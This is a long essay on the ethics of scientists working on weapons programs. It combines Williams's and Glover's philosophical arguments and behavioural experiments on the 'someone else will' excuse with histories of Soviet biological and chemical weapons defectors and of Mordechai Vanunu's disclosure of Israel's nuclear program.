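Even if the country should build the weapon, it doesn't follow that any particular scientist has to help. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams deliberately makes this choice hard for George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, and can't find a job. His wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post researching chemical weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on the research either, but he points out that George's refusal won't make the laboratory go away.

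Williams's objection to taking the job appears in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarians judge an action by how much happiness it produces, so they count George's opposition to such weapons as one satisfaction among many, which greater satisfactions can outweigh. Williams thought it was absurd to treat a commitment on which someone has built his life this way. If George gives it up because other people's plans have changed which choice produces the most happiness, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, and Williams called this "an attack on his integrity."

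Williams accepted that consequences can sometimes outweigh integrity. In his companion case, Jim can save a group of villagers from execution by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. He gave no rule for deciding when they do, so a weapons scientist could accept everything he says about integrity and still think the threat from Hitler made the scientist's situation more like Jim's. An appeal to integrity also gives someone like Teller little reason to refuse, since his convictions did not oppose the work.

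Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" focuses more on consequences. In one example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, so a harm too small to notice can still be real. Some effects, however, have an absolute threshold, and contributions achieve nothing if the total falls short, like votes for a losing candidate. A bomb seems to have such a threshold, because it either works or doesn't. But the time scientists save in building it can be divided among them. If a thousand equally useful scientists bring a bomb forward by a year, each one's share is almost nine hours.

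Glover also saw a danger in accepting the replaceability argument even where it is correct. According to lecture notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the worry is that people would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behavior. One solution the notes describe is to keep the idea secret from most people. Secrecy would hardly help in a weapons laboratory, where clever people can work out the argument for themselves.

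### Why the two arguments don't add up

Suppose a scientist at Los Alamos believed both the rival-threat argument and the replaceability argument. The more replaceable she was, the less she helped hold off Germany by staying.

In the first case of the worked example, once the rival has responded, a successful program scores −37 and a failed one −90, a difference of 53 points. Her staying is worth about half a point if her departure would lower the chance of success by one percentage point, and nothing if someone equally good would take over at once.

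She can still hold both beliefs without contradiction. The rival-threat argument can show that the program is justified, and replaceability can show that she does no extra harm by joining it. But together they show only that she is permitted to stay, not that she is obliged to, so if she says she had no choice, she must be relying on some other reason.

Individuals are also easier to replace than groups. Los Alamos managed without Rotblat, but it could not have replaced everyone at Wilson's meeting in the spring of 1945. And a scientist's labor is easier to replace than their judgment or conscience. A replacement might do the same calculations but be less willing to object or to tell outsiders what was going on, which could be a reason for a scrupulous scientist to stay.

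Governments sometimes make the replaceability argument too. In October 2016 members of the British Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that if Britain pulled out, Western competitors with fewer scruples would soon take its place. His answer sounds much like the rival-threat argument but differs from it, because he was not claiming that these other suppliers threatened Britain.

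### Experiments on "someone else will"

The Johnson example comes from *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), which tested whether people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to matter. It built on an experiment in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), in which people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The instructions told participants that the mouse was young and healthy and that its life was "entrusted to your care" (quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men*, 2013). About 46 percent of people deciding alone were willing to let it die for 10 euros. In markets with many buyers and sellers, about 76 percent would trade its life for 10 euros or less.

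Traders in a market can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal, but they also bargain, share the blame and see what others do. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue for the opposite reading of the results. Later experimenters found that the difference disappeared when people deciding alone also made repeated choices.

The follow-up study isolated the excuse better. Of its 252 participants, 124 decided alone whether to take 10 euros and have one mouse killed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Each member could take 10 euros, but if even one did, all eight mice died. Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 percent did, including at least one person in every group, so all of the groups' mice died.

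People who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were much more likely to take the money. But about 18 percent of those who were certain they could not save the mice refused it, as Williams might have hoped George would.

Falk and colleagues repeated the test with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. People could keep 10 euros or give 15 to the charity, and in groups of eight, one person keeping the money cancelled the whole group's donation of 120 euros. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups. When the same groups played again, knowing the first result, the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

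At least two people in each of these charity groups took the money, so the charity got nothing, and each of them could truthfully have said that refusing alone would not have saved the donation. Participants greatly overestimated how much their choices mattered. The researchers expect that people with more accurate beliefs would have behaved even more selfishly.

A clear social norm against an act may weaken the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. In experiments by Bartling and Özdemir, people who turned down a profitable but unethical deal might see a competitor take it. Their 2017 working paper reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly without such a norm. The published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), says only that the data are consistent with the possibility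 that a clear norm can limit the effect. Los Alamos had no such norm against building the bomb.

*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports preliminary results from 2,369 people in Germany. Participants chose between products such as a cheap flight from Munich to Paris and a more expensive train journey with much lower carbon emissions. The researchers turned some of the choices into real payments or donations to a climate charity. Telling people that someone else might take the seat led more of them to choose the flight and made them think selfish choices were more common. Telling them the seat might otherwise go to waste had a stronger effect. Franck's committee had answered a similar excuse, based on the money spent on the bomb.

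### Experiments on thinking the worst of others

The rival-threat argument also depends on beliefs about someone else's intentions, and people might adopt whatever beliefs suit them. *Conveniently Upset*, a draft by Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011), opens with a French proverb, "He who wants to kill his dog, accuses it of rabies." In its game, an allocator and a seller start with ten tokens each. The allocator can take tokens from the seller. At the same time, the seller can accept a private payment for lowering the value of everyone's tokens. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two, but sellers didn't know about these limits, so the limits gave allocators no reason to expect sellers to behave differently.

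Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) found that allocators who could take more tokens thought worse of the sellers. On average, they guessed that 69 percent of sellers had accepted the payment, while allocators who could take only two tokens guessed 49 percent. The true figure was 75 percent, so the allocators with more to gain were closer to the truth, even though their lower opinion of the sellers looks like an excuse for greed. The others were too trusting.

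Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, point this out and add a game closer to an arms race. Two players again start with ten tokens each. The first can take any even number from the second, who can then give up remaining tokens to take back two for each one given up. The first player can therefore claim to be striking in self-defense. Among 80 first players, 62.5 percent took everything. These players expected worse treatment than the more restrained ones did, but first players as a group were about as accurate as neutral observers. The group guessed that an opponent left alone would take 6.7 tokens, the observers guessed 6.3, and the real average was 5.6. The differences were too small to rule out chance.

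The same data show that a small first strike could backfire. When the first player took two tokens, the second took back an average of 8.5, which left the first player with fewer tokens than if they had taken none. Taking all ten removed any danger of retaliation. A country that starts a weapons program usually can't disarm its rival like this, so it is more like the player who takes two.

When Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated the original game in Switzerland, they again found that people who could take more thought worse of the other player, though no worse than the facts justified. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a version in Cologne with 118 people and found nearly the reverse. Of the allocators who could take only two tokens, 86 percent thought their seller had accepted the payment, compared with 57 percent of those who could take eight. In fact, 80 percent of sellers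 had accepted it. Experiments therefore give little support to the idea that people readily invent a hostile rival to excuse themselves.

### From mice to weapons

These experiments differ greatly from work in a weapons laboratory. Most participants were students making anonymous choices for a few euros, and they had no careers to protect or superiors to please. The mice were also surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, although participants learned this only afterward.

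The excuse about replacement probably carries over better than the results about belief, because it requires only a large group in which one person's refusal won't stop the harm. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. In the two group experiments it was 13 and 19 percentage points, so most of those who took the money would probably have taken it if they had been deciding alone. A weapons scientist also has motives that the experiments left out, such as patriotism and interest in the work, and may not think the work is wrong.

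In the belief experiments, players guessing their opponents' behavior knew the rules and could usually earn money for accuracy, and no one with a stake in their decision was telling them what to believe. Scientists in a secret program usually have to rely on information from officials who want the work to continue. They may judge that information honestly and still believe in a threat that doesn't exist.

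## Who spoke out in the Soviet Union's secret biological and chemical weapons programs?

For most of two decades, Soviet officials told the biologists in their weapons program that the United States was secretly making biological weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969, and the Soviet program was violating a treaty. The Soviet program is the closest precedent for a covert AI program that violates an agreement.

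### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, and the United States soon destroyed its stockpile. Britain had proposed a treaty banning these weapons, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft.

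At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own program, which dated from 1928. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that officially made medicines. Kanatjan Alibekov, an army doctor who later called himself Ken Alibek, was its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992.

Most estimates of the biological weapons program's workforce come from Alibek. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), puts it at more than 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites him for higher figures of about 70,000 in all and 40,000 in Biopreparat, of whom some 9,000 were scientists and engineers. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Raymond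 Zilinskas's history of the program, gives 65,000. The estimates are close, but they may not be independent.

The scientists who asked for the expansion did so partly because they wanted laboratories. Soviet biologists had fallen far behind after Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favored, suppressed genetics for decades. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that they decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. According to Alibek, Yury Ovchinnikov, the vice president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded skeptical generals by arguing that it was dangerous to be behind the West.

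Igor Domaradsky, a geneticist who joined in the early 1970s, wrote in his memoirs that he had seen the work as strictly scientific and had moral doubts only later. He added that few people who resisted the government's offers "got a chance to work."

### What the staff were told about America

Biopreparat had one cover story for outsiders and another for its own staff, according to Leitenberg's slides for a University of Maryland (2013) presentation. Outsiders heard that the institutes did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of the work. Most employees heard that the secret part was defensive. Only people with a special clearance were told that they were making weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Many others must have guessed. Domaradsky said that only someone very young could have failed to understand what the work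 was for.

Scientists at the Defense Ministry's own institutes knew about the convention. Their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it and that their job was to defend the motherland. Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the convention. The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave them occasional briefings on the American threat but never offered evidence. *Pravda* reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print the articles that said what it banned.

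Alibek did hear about the treaty banning biological weapons, perhaps because he was an army officer. In 1975, when he was a new recruit at a Biopreparat plant in Omutninsk, a KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed it, but added, "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek said he believed so too. The conversation took five minutes, and he wrote that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

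Some of the recruits were uneasy, but nobody in Alibek's group left. "Kan, we're doctors!" one recruit said to him. "How can we do this?" About four months into his training, Alibek tried to get out by asking his father, a wounded veteran, to write to the defense minister and request that his son be transferred closer to his parents. The minister replied warmly that the country could not spare him. Alibek felt trapped, then flattered, and went back to work.

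They had some reason to suspect the United States. After 1969 the Army opened a medical research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the old American weapons program, and some of the former weapons scientists worked there on defense. Biopreparat itself was hiding weapons work behind medical research, so its managers could easily imagine that the Americans were doing the same.

American agencies had also deliberately encouraged the suspicion. From about 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviets false information about American research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive program continued. White House staff and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

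Whether the deception made any difference is disputed, and the historian Leitenberg has himself given different answers. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes him and Zilinskas as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later he told Congress he had concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention. The Soviet officials and scientists he interviewed had never heard of it, and the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The deception ended only months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion, so it could have had some influence, though nobody has found evidence that it did.

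Soviet leaders may not have believed in the American program. Leitenberg's slides also list the possibility that they saw the American withdrawal as a chance to gain an advantage. In that case, the leaders hoped for a monopoly of their own rather than fearing a rival's, and only their staff thought they were working against an American threat. The weapons were also poorly suited to that threat. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems the Soviets built could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska.

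In 1990 Alibek asked for evidence of an American program. He met two generals, one from the KGB and one from the GRU, the military intelligence service, and asked for the names, locations and commanders of any American facilities built in the previous twenty years. A few weeks later they named Plum Island, an animal quarantine station near New York, and a site in Illinois that he knew the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. He told them they had just gone through their old files. This shook him, but he still could not believe that the Americans had no program.

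### Pasechnik goes to Paris

By then another senior scientist had told the West about Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik ran its Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, which had worked on turning germs into fine powder and on spraying them from cruise missiles. In October 1989 he visited a French equipment maker with Alibek's permission and did not return to Moscow, where his wife was waiting for him at the airport. According to Alibek, Pasechnik was the first scientist or technician to defect in the agency's fifteen years.

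Pasechnik, an institute director, told the British that Biopreparat's real business was weapons and that it was genetically engineering germs for them. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed a program ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. Both had suspected something since 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk near a military laboratory and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Outsiders had still missed most of the program for more than a decade before Pasechnik described it.

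Pasechnik's motives are less clear. An encyclopedia article, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, quotes him as telling the British that he "couldn't sleep at night" because he kept thinking about the work. Alibek remembered a depressed man of 51 who doubted that he had accomplished what he wanted and dreaded compulsory retirement at 55. Both accounts may be accurate. Neither says he learned that the Americans had no program, so his case isn't evidence of what people do when they learn that.

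At a meeting in Moscow to limit the damage, one Biopreparat official proposed killing Pasechnik. A KGB colonel quickly ended that discussion. The officials decided to destroy all traces of secret work at his institute and make it genuinely civilian.

The American and British governments protested privately. Alibek dates their first protest to late 1989, while Leitenberg gives March 1990 in his testimony and May 1990 in his slides. Biopreparat wrote most of the Soviet reply, which claimed that all the research was defensive. Alibek took the reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what's written here is true" and then signed it.

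According to Leitenberg, Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the program, but he denied it each time. He also said he had heard that the Americans had one.

The two governments kept Pasechnik's information from the public. A former American official told Alibek that they feared a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger other arms control talks, and that they expected private pressure to work. Alibek thought their silence gave Biopreparat two more years to develop weapons. The Spectator (1993) said it was the first to name Pasechnik in the British press, more than three years after he defected.

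The pressure did lead to an exchange of visits. In January 1991 Alibek, who was in charge of concealment, escorted American and British experts around Biopreparat sites that he had ordered disinfected. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the British team leader asked to look inside an unlit room, and his guide tried to snatch his flashlight. Test explosions had pitted the walls, but the guide said the marks came from workmen's hammers.

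### Alibek sees the American sites

Alibek went on the return visit in December 1991 as one of thirteen Soviet delegates. By his account, he had started to doubt that the Americans had much of a program, but a military briefing before the trip revived his suspicions. An officer showed satellite photographs of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber, and of supposed weapons containers being moved at Pine Bluff, Arkansas.

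Alibek wrote that what he saw at the American sites convinced him that the United States no longer worked on biological weapons. A round building held a pile of gray powder, which a Soviet colonel tasted and confirmed was road salt. Alibek counted two anthrax specialists at Fort Detrick, compared with two thousand in the Soviet program. In an old plant at Pine Bluff, he picked up a notebook from the floor and found that its entries dated from 1973. Another colonel stopped the bus to climb a structure that turned out to be a water tower. Alibek came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had always known the American program was over, and had kept up the story that it continued to give people like him "a sense of urgency."

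Back in Moscow, Biopreparat's director, Yury Kalinin, helped write a summary of the delegation's report. The summary claimed the visit had proved that the Americans still had a weapons program. Alibek, who had left the army in January 1992, called this "the last straw" and resigned from Biopreparat.

Alibek seems to be a clear case of someone who stopped when his justification failed. But thirteen people saw the same sites, and he doesn't mention anyone else who resigned over what they saw. Lev Sandakchiev, the head of Vector, said during the trip that the Americans were "doing nothing here," but he stayed in his job.

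Alibek also had other reasons to go. He had been feuding with Kalinin for about two years. He was a Kazakh officer of a state that broke up during the trip, and in Washington he had asked, half joking, whether he could find a job in America. He had tried to shrink the program in 1990, before he had seen any American site. With Kalinin's consent, he drafted an order ending Biopreparat's offensive work, and Gorbachev signed it. Someone had added a paragraph telling the agency to keep its plants ready for production. But Alibek had argued at the time that cutting production could save the research, and that the agency could return to full capacity within months.

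His resignation and his disclosure were also separate decisions. After leaving Biopreparat, he worked in business in Moscow for several months. Police watched his building, and he suspected that the KGB was tapping his phone. Officials in newly independent Kazakhstan offered to make him a general if he would run a biological directorate, but he refused, citing the convention. A friend in the KGB then let slip that the authorities would never let him go abroad with his family. In the fall of 1992 he smuggled them out to the United States, knowing that his hosts would expect him to tell them everything. By his own account, then, he quit because of the American visit, but he went to the United States mostly because he was afraid and had no future at home.

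Some of Alibek's account is doubtful. *Biohazard* opens with a 1988 meeting about loading anthrax onto SS-18 missiles aimed at American cities. Leitenberg says in his slides that no such weapon existed and that Alibek did not mention one in his debriefings. He also rejects the story, repeated by Alibek, that the Soviets used the disease tularemia as a weapon at Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek later worked in American biodefense, so he had an interest in making the threat sound large. He is more reliable on the main points, because the Politburo papers confirm that the program existed and Soviet intelligence never located an American one.

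### What the disclosures achieved

Alibek could tell the Americans about production, which Pasechnik had known little about. During a year of interviews, officials mostly asked him which stockpiles and plants had been shut down. When he warned that some research was continuing, one official told him that "diplomacy requires us to keep silent."

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had by then admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. In April 1992 he banned it by decree, and in September Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories. But he left the program's military leaders in their posts, and the talks on access had collapsed by 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, officials went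 back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

The disclosures were therefore a partial success. They led to visits and an official admission, and aid programs later gave Western experts access to Biopreparat's converted plants. But the military sites stayed closed, because the governments that had the information couldn't force Russia to open them and wanted other things from it.

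### Mirzayanov tells the newspapers

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who spent 26 years at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons, went public with what he knew. According to The Moscow Times' *Court overturns award for Mirzayanov*, he had headed the institute's counterintelligence department. Part of his job was to make sure no telltale chemicals escaped into the air or water, so he knew both what the institute was making and how it hid the work.

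The institute had developed a new class of nerve agents called Novichok, or "newcomer." In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1994), the journalist David Wise described one as eight to ten times as powerful as anything in the American arsenal. Meanwhile, diplomats were finishing a convention to ban chemical weapons, and countries began signing it in January 1993. In Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*, Mirzayanov says he and hundreds of colleagues had taken part in "a conspiracy against the future convention." He thought keeping the agents secret would keep them off the convention's lists.

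There is little evidence of what he believed in his earlier years in the work. Long afterward he called it a "dirty business" and said, "I just did my job" (Komadovsky and Burmistrova, *Novichok scientist's 'deep regret' over his role*). He joined the new democratic movement while Gorbachev was denying that the chemical program existed. He objected to his own government's deceit, and he doesn't seem to have learned anything new about the Americans.

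Mirzayanov first protested through the usual channels at his institute, without success, according to *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov* by Outskirts Press, which published his memoir. In 1991 he hinted at the program in a short article in the newspaper *Kuranty*. Only his employer and the KGB noticed, and he lost his job. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account in *Moscow News*, and he also talked to the *Baltimore Sun*.

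Security officers arrested both men on October 22. They released Fyodorov after a day but charged Mirzayanov with revealing state secrets, although he denied publishing any formulas. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the research, if it existed, would break no formal commitment, because nobody had signed the chemical convention yet. The Independent notes that the research would still have contradicted pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin.

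Mirzayanov's closed trial began in January 1994. He refused to attend and went back to jail, where he spent about 40 days in all. American scientists campaigned for him, the American and German governments pressured Russia, and in March the prosecutor dropped every charge. A court awarded him 30 million rubles (about $15,500) in compensation, but another court overturned the award. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Novichok had never existed, although Russia had tried Mirzayanov for revealing it.

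### Why so few

Pasechnik and Alibek are the only publicly known defectors from a biological program of some 65,000 people. The Federation of American Scientists mentions others whose names are still secret, and Leitenberg's slides refer to one from Pasechnik's old institute in 1992. Most of the 65,000 had little to disclose. If Biopreparat had the same share of fully cleared staff as Vector, only 200 to 300 of its employees officially knew that the work was offensive. Two defectors would be about one in a hundred of that group, which is not obviously rarer than Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos. But many more people had guessed, and almost all of them kept quiet too.

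A false belief about the rival explains less about who spoke out than one might expect. It helped keep Alibek at work for sixteen years, and losing it helped end his career, but it played no clear part in what Pasechnik or Mirzayanov did. The officials best placed to see that the threat was imaginary mostly defended the program, as Kalinin did after the American visit.

All three men had someone to tell. Pasechnik could reach people abroad on a trip to Paris, and Alibek had the business card of a Pentagon official who had escorted his delegation. Mirzayanov stayed in Moscow, but he had newspapers willing to print his story and foreigners willing to defend him, neither of which he could have counted on ten years earlier.

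The weakening of the Soviet state also mattered, and the best evidence is Alibek's two attempts to quit. In 1975 he already doubted whether a doctor should do such work, but a polite letter from the defense minister was enough to keep him there. When Kalinin refused his resignation in 1992, Alibek handed in his passes and drove home. The state's weakening mattered less for Pasechnik, who left before it broke up and mainly needed permission to travel.

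## What happened when Mordechai Vanunu exposed Israel's weapons program?

Mordechai Vanunu, like Pasechnik and Alibek, waited until he was abroad to reveal what his government was hiding. He had worked for almost nine years at the Negev Nuclear Research Center near Dimona, where Israel makes plutonium for nuclear weapons. In September 1986 he gave the *Sunday Times* of London photographs he had secretly taken there. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons.

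### A technician with a camera

Vanunu moved to Israel from Morocco with his family in 1963, when he was ten. He served in the army during the 1973 war with Egypt and Syria and later dropped out of a physics course. A friend of his brother's then told him that Dimona was advertising well-paid jobs. He signed a secrecy agreement and started there in early 1977 as a technician and shift manager. He seems to have taken the job for the pay, not because of any view about Israel's enemies.

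Vanunu's politics changed while he worked at Dimona and studied at Ben-Gurion University. He opposed the 1982 war in Lebanon, and when the army called him up for it, he refused field duties and worked in the kitchen. He campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens and in 1984 formed a student group with five Arab and four Jewish members. Dimona's security office questioned him three times that year, according to *40 years later* (Hall, 2026), an article for a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons.

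In early 1985 the center laid him off, along with many other workers, because of government cuts. His union got him his job back. He then smuggled in a camera and took 57 photographs. He resigned on October 27, 1985, after his superiors had repeatedly tried to move him to less sensitive work. They had known about his politics for more than a year but had still let him keep his access to one of the country's most important secrets.

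### London and Rome

Vanunu left Israel in January 1986, traveled through Asia and settled in Sydney, where he joined an Anglican church. There he met Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, who told him his story could be worth up to $1 million. Guerrero approached the *Sunday Times*, whose reporter Peter Hounam interviewed Vanunu and flew with him to London in September.

The newspaper had recently mistaken forged Hitler diaries for genuine ones, so it checked Vanunu's story carefully. It sent a reporter to Israel to confirm his identity. It also asked Frank Barnaby, who had worked at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Theodore Taylor, the former Los Alamos bomb designer, to examine his technical evidence. Both found the account credible.

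The checks took weeks, which gave Israel time to find Vanunu. The newspaper also showed the Israeli embassy some of the photographs and asked for a response. Officials denied the story and called him a minor technician who knew little about the reactor. The Israeli government did not want to damage its relations with Margaret Thatcher by seizing him in Britain, so an agent of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, posed as an American tourist called Cindy and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her. Mossad agents overpowered and drugged him there on September 30 and put him on a ship to Israel. The *Sunday Times* published his story on October 5, while he was still at sea.

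Israel admitted in November that it was holding Vanunu. To tell the press how he had got there, he wrote "hijacked in Rome" on his hand, with the date and flight number, and held it against the window of a prison van.

His trial for treason and espionage opened in August 1987 behind closed doors. Guards made him wear a motorcycle helmet to hide his face, and police turned on sirens to drown out his voice. In March 1988 three judges convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served all 18, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Hall reports that an Israeli member of parliament said the order for solitary confinement came from the security services, not from a court.

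### How many bombs?

Vanunu said that Dimona produced about 30 kilograms of plutonium a year and that each weapon used about 4. From his information, the experts estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for about 150 weapons. That many weapons would need 600 kilograms, or twenty years of production at the rate he gave. Vanunu had worked at the plant for less than nine years, during which it would have made about 260 kilograms, enough for 65 weapons, so more than half of the estimate depends on what Dimona produced before he arrived.

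The estimated number of weapons also depends on how much plutonium goes into each one. *Nuclear Weapons and Fissile Material in Israel*, from Johnston's Archive, gives 6 kilograms as the traditional conservative figure, which would reduce an estimate of 150 weapons to 100. It also cites an analysis concluding that low-yield weapons could use as little as 1 kilogram.

Vanunu also described how the plant separated lithium-6, which is used to make tritium, a gas that increases the power of a fission bomb. Barnaby and Taylor concluded that Israel might be making bombs boosted in this way. Vanunu had no specific evidence of full hydrogen bombs, because he had worked on producing materials and not on weapon parts.

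Despite these uncertainties, Vanunu's evidence changed what outsiders believed. Albright (2015) writes in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory* that it revealed a larger program than most analysts had assumed. Israel's reaction also supports Vanunu's main claim, since a government has little reason to kidnap and try a man for giving away secrets he invented, but it doesn't confirm his figures.

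Most later estimates of the arsenal are lower. A 2013 Los Angeles Times headline was *Israel has 80 nuclear warheads, can make 115 to 190 more*. Kristensen and Korda, in *Israeli nuclear forces*, put the total at around 90 in January 2024, but noted that some analysts thought it could be as high as 300. The Federation of American Scientists, where Kristensen works, also estimated 90 in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*.

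These lower numbers don't contradict Vanunu, because the estimate of 90 is how many weapons Israel has probably made, while the estimate of 150 was how many it could make from its plutonium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) bases the estimate of 90 largely on Israel's plutonium and on the number of missiles and aircraft that could carry the warheads. RECNA (2020), a nuclear disarmament center at Nagasaki University, calculates that Israel has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for 167 to 250 warheads, but reports that experts doubt Israel has used all of this material.

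RECNA's figures raise a question about Vanunu's production rate of 30 kilograms of plutonium a year. RECNA puts Israel's stock at about 900 kilograms in late 2014. According to Albright, Israel built its first weapon shortly before the June 1967 war, so it must have been producing plutonium for almost fifty years by 2014. That averages less than 20 kilograms a year. Production may have been higher while Vanunu was there, or his figure may have been too high. Outsiders can't settle this because Israel doesn't allow international inspectors into Dimona.

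### The argument of a small state

Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, believed a tiny new country with hostile neighbors needed a nuclear deterrent, according to NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own*. Some historians say he meant the weapons only as a last resort. Dimona opened in 1958, and for a decade Israel told American officials it was a textile factory.

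Ben-Gurion's argument is stronger than the usual rival-threat argument because it doesn't require the rival to be building the same weapon. Rotblat started working on a bomb because Germany might get one. Israel's neighbors had no bomb, but their ordinary armies might have destroyed the country, and Israel was founded only three years after the Holocaust. Its leaders could reasonably think that Israel, unlike its neighbors, could not survive losing a war. They could see the armies and didn't have to guess about a secret program, so no discovery about an enemy's laboratories could show that Israel's bomb was unnecessary.

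One objection is that the bomb did not prevent war, since Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, about six years after Israel built its first weapon. A defender can reply that the bomb was meant only to prevent the country's destruction, and Israel survived. But nobody can show that the bomb was the reason, because Israel also won the war on the ground.

A more serious objection is that Israel's bomb gives its enemies a reason to want one. Israel tries to limit this danger through nuclear ambiguity, its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Its enemies still have reason to be careful, but their governments face less pressure to respond than they would after an open announcement. Officially, Israel says it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

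Ambiguity also helps Israel's relations with the United States. In 1969 President Nixon and Golda Meir, the Israeli prime minister, reportedly reached an understanding that the United States would not publicly challenge Israel's nuclear policy as long as Israel kept it ambiguous. Critics add that openly admitting to having nuclear weapons could cost Israel billions of dollars in aid, because American law restricts funding for countries that spread them.

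Israeli officials could therefore argue that Vanunu had endangered a policy that protected the country. But evidence of a large arsenal might make a deterrent more convincing. The BESA Center (2026), an Israeli research institute, argues that the government should now move toward "selective nuclear disclosure," mainly because of Iran. Under that proposal the government would choose what to reveal, whereas Vanunu, a technician, made that choice himself.

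### Grievance, conversion and conviction

According to Amnesty International UK, Vanunu maintained that he acted out of conscience, to warn the public about the dangers of Israel's nuclear weapons. In a recorded interrogation shortly before his release in 2004, he said he was neither a traitor nor a spy and "only wanted the world to know what was happening." He also said a Jewish state was unnecessary. If he already believed this in 1986, he had no reason to accept an argument for protecting that state with nuclear weapons. But by the time of the interrogation he had spent almost 18 years in an Israeli prison, which may have changed his views.

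He also had less idealistic motives. He resented what he saw as the dominance of Jews of European origin in Israeli society and felt that Dimona's managers looked down on him because he was Moroccan. He had lost his job once, and Guerrero had told him he could become rich.

The dates help separate some of these motives. Vanunu was politically active by 1982, so his opposition to the government did not begin with the layoff. He took the photographs in 1985 but did not become a Christian until the summer of 1986, so his conversion can't explain why he took them. It may have helped him decide to publish them, since he had left Israel months earlier without going to a newspaper. But around the same time he met Guerrero, a journalist who offered to sell the story, and that would explain the timing equally well.

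Vanunu's grievance and his conviction are harder to separate. He took the photographs after the layoff, when he had both a political reason and a personal one. He also saw discrimination as a political issue, so his anger about his treatment at Dimona was probably part of his politics. The money is weak evidence for either motive, because he wrote that he meant to share it with his church.

The best evidence that Vanunu acted from conviction comes from 1998, when the authorities denied him parole because he would not promise never to talk about Dimona or his kidnapping. Someone who had mainly wanted money would probably have promised. But anger at the state could also explain his refusal, and his convictions may have grown stronger in prison, much as Sakharov's certainty may have grown with his work.

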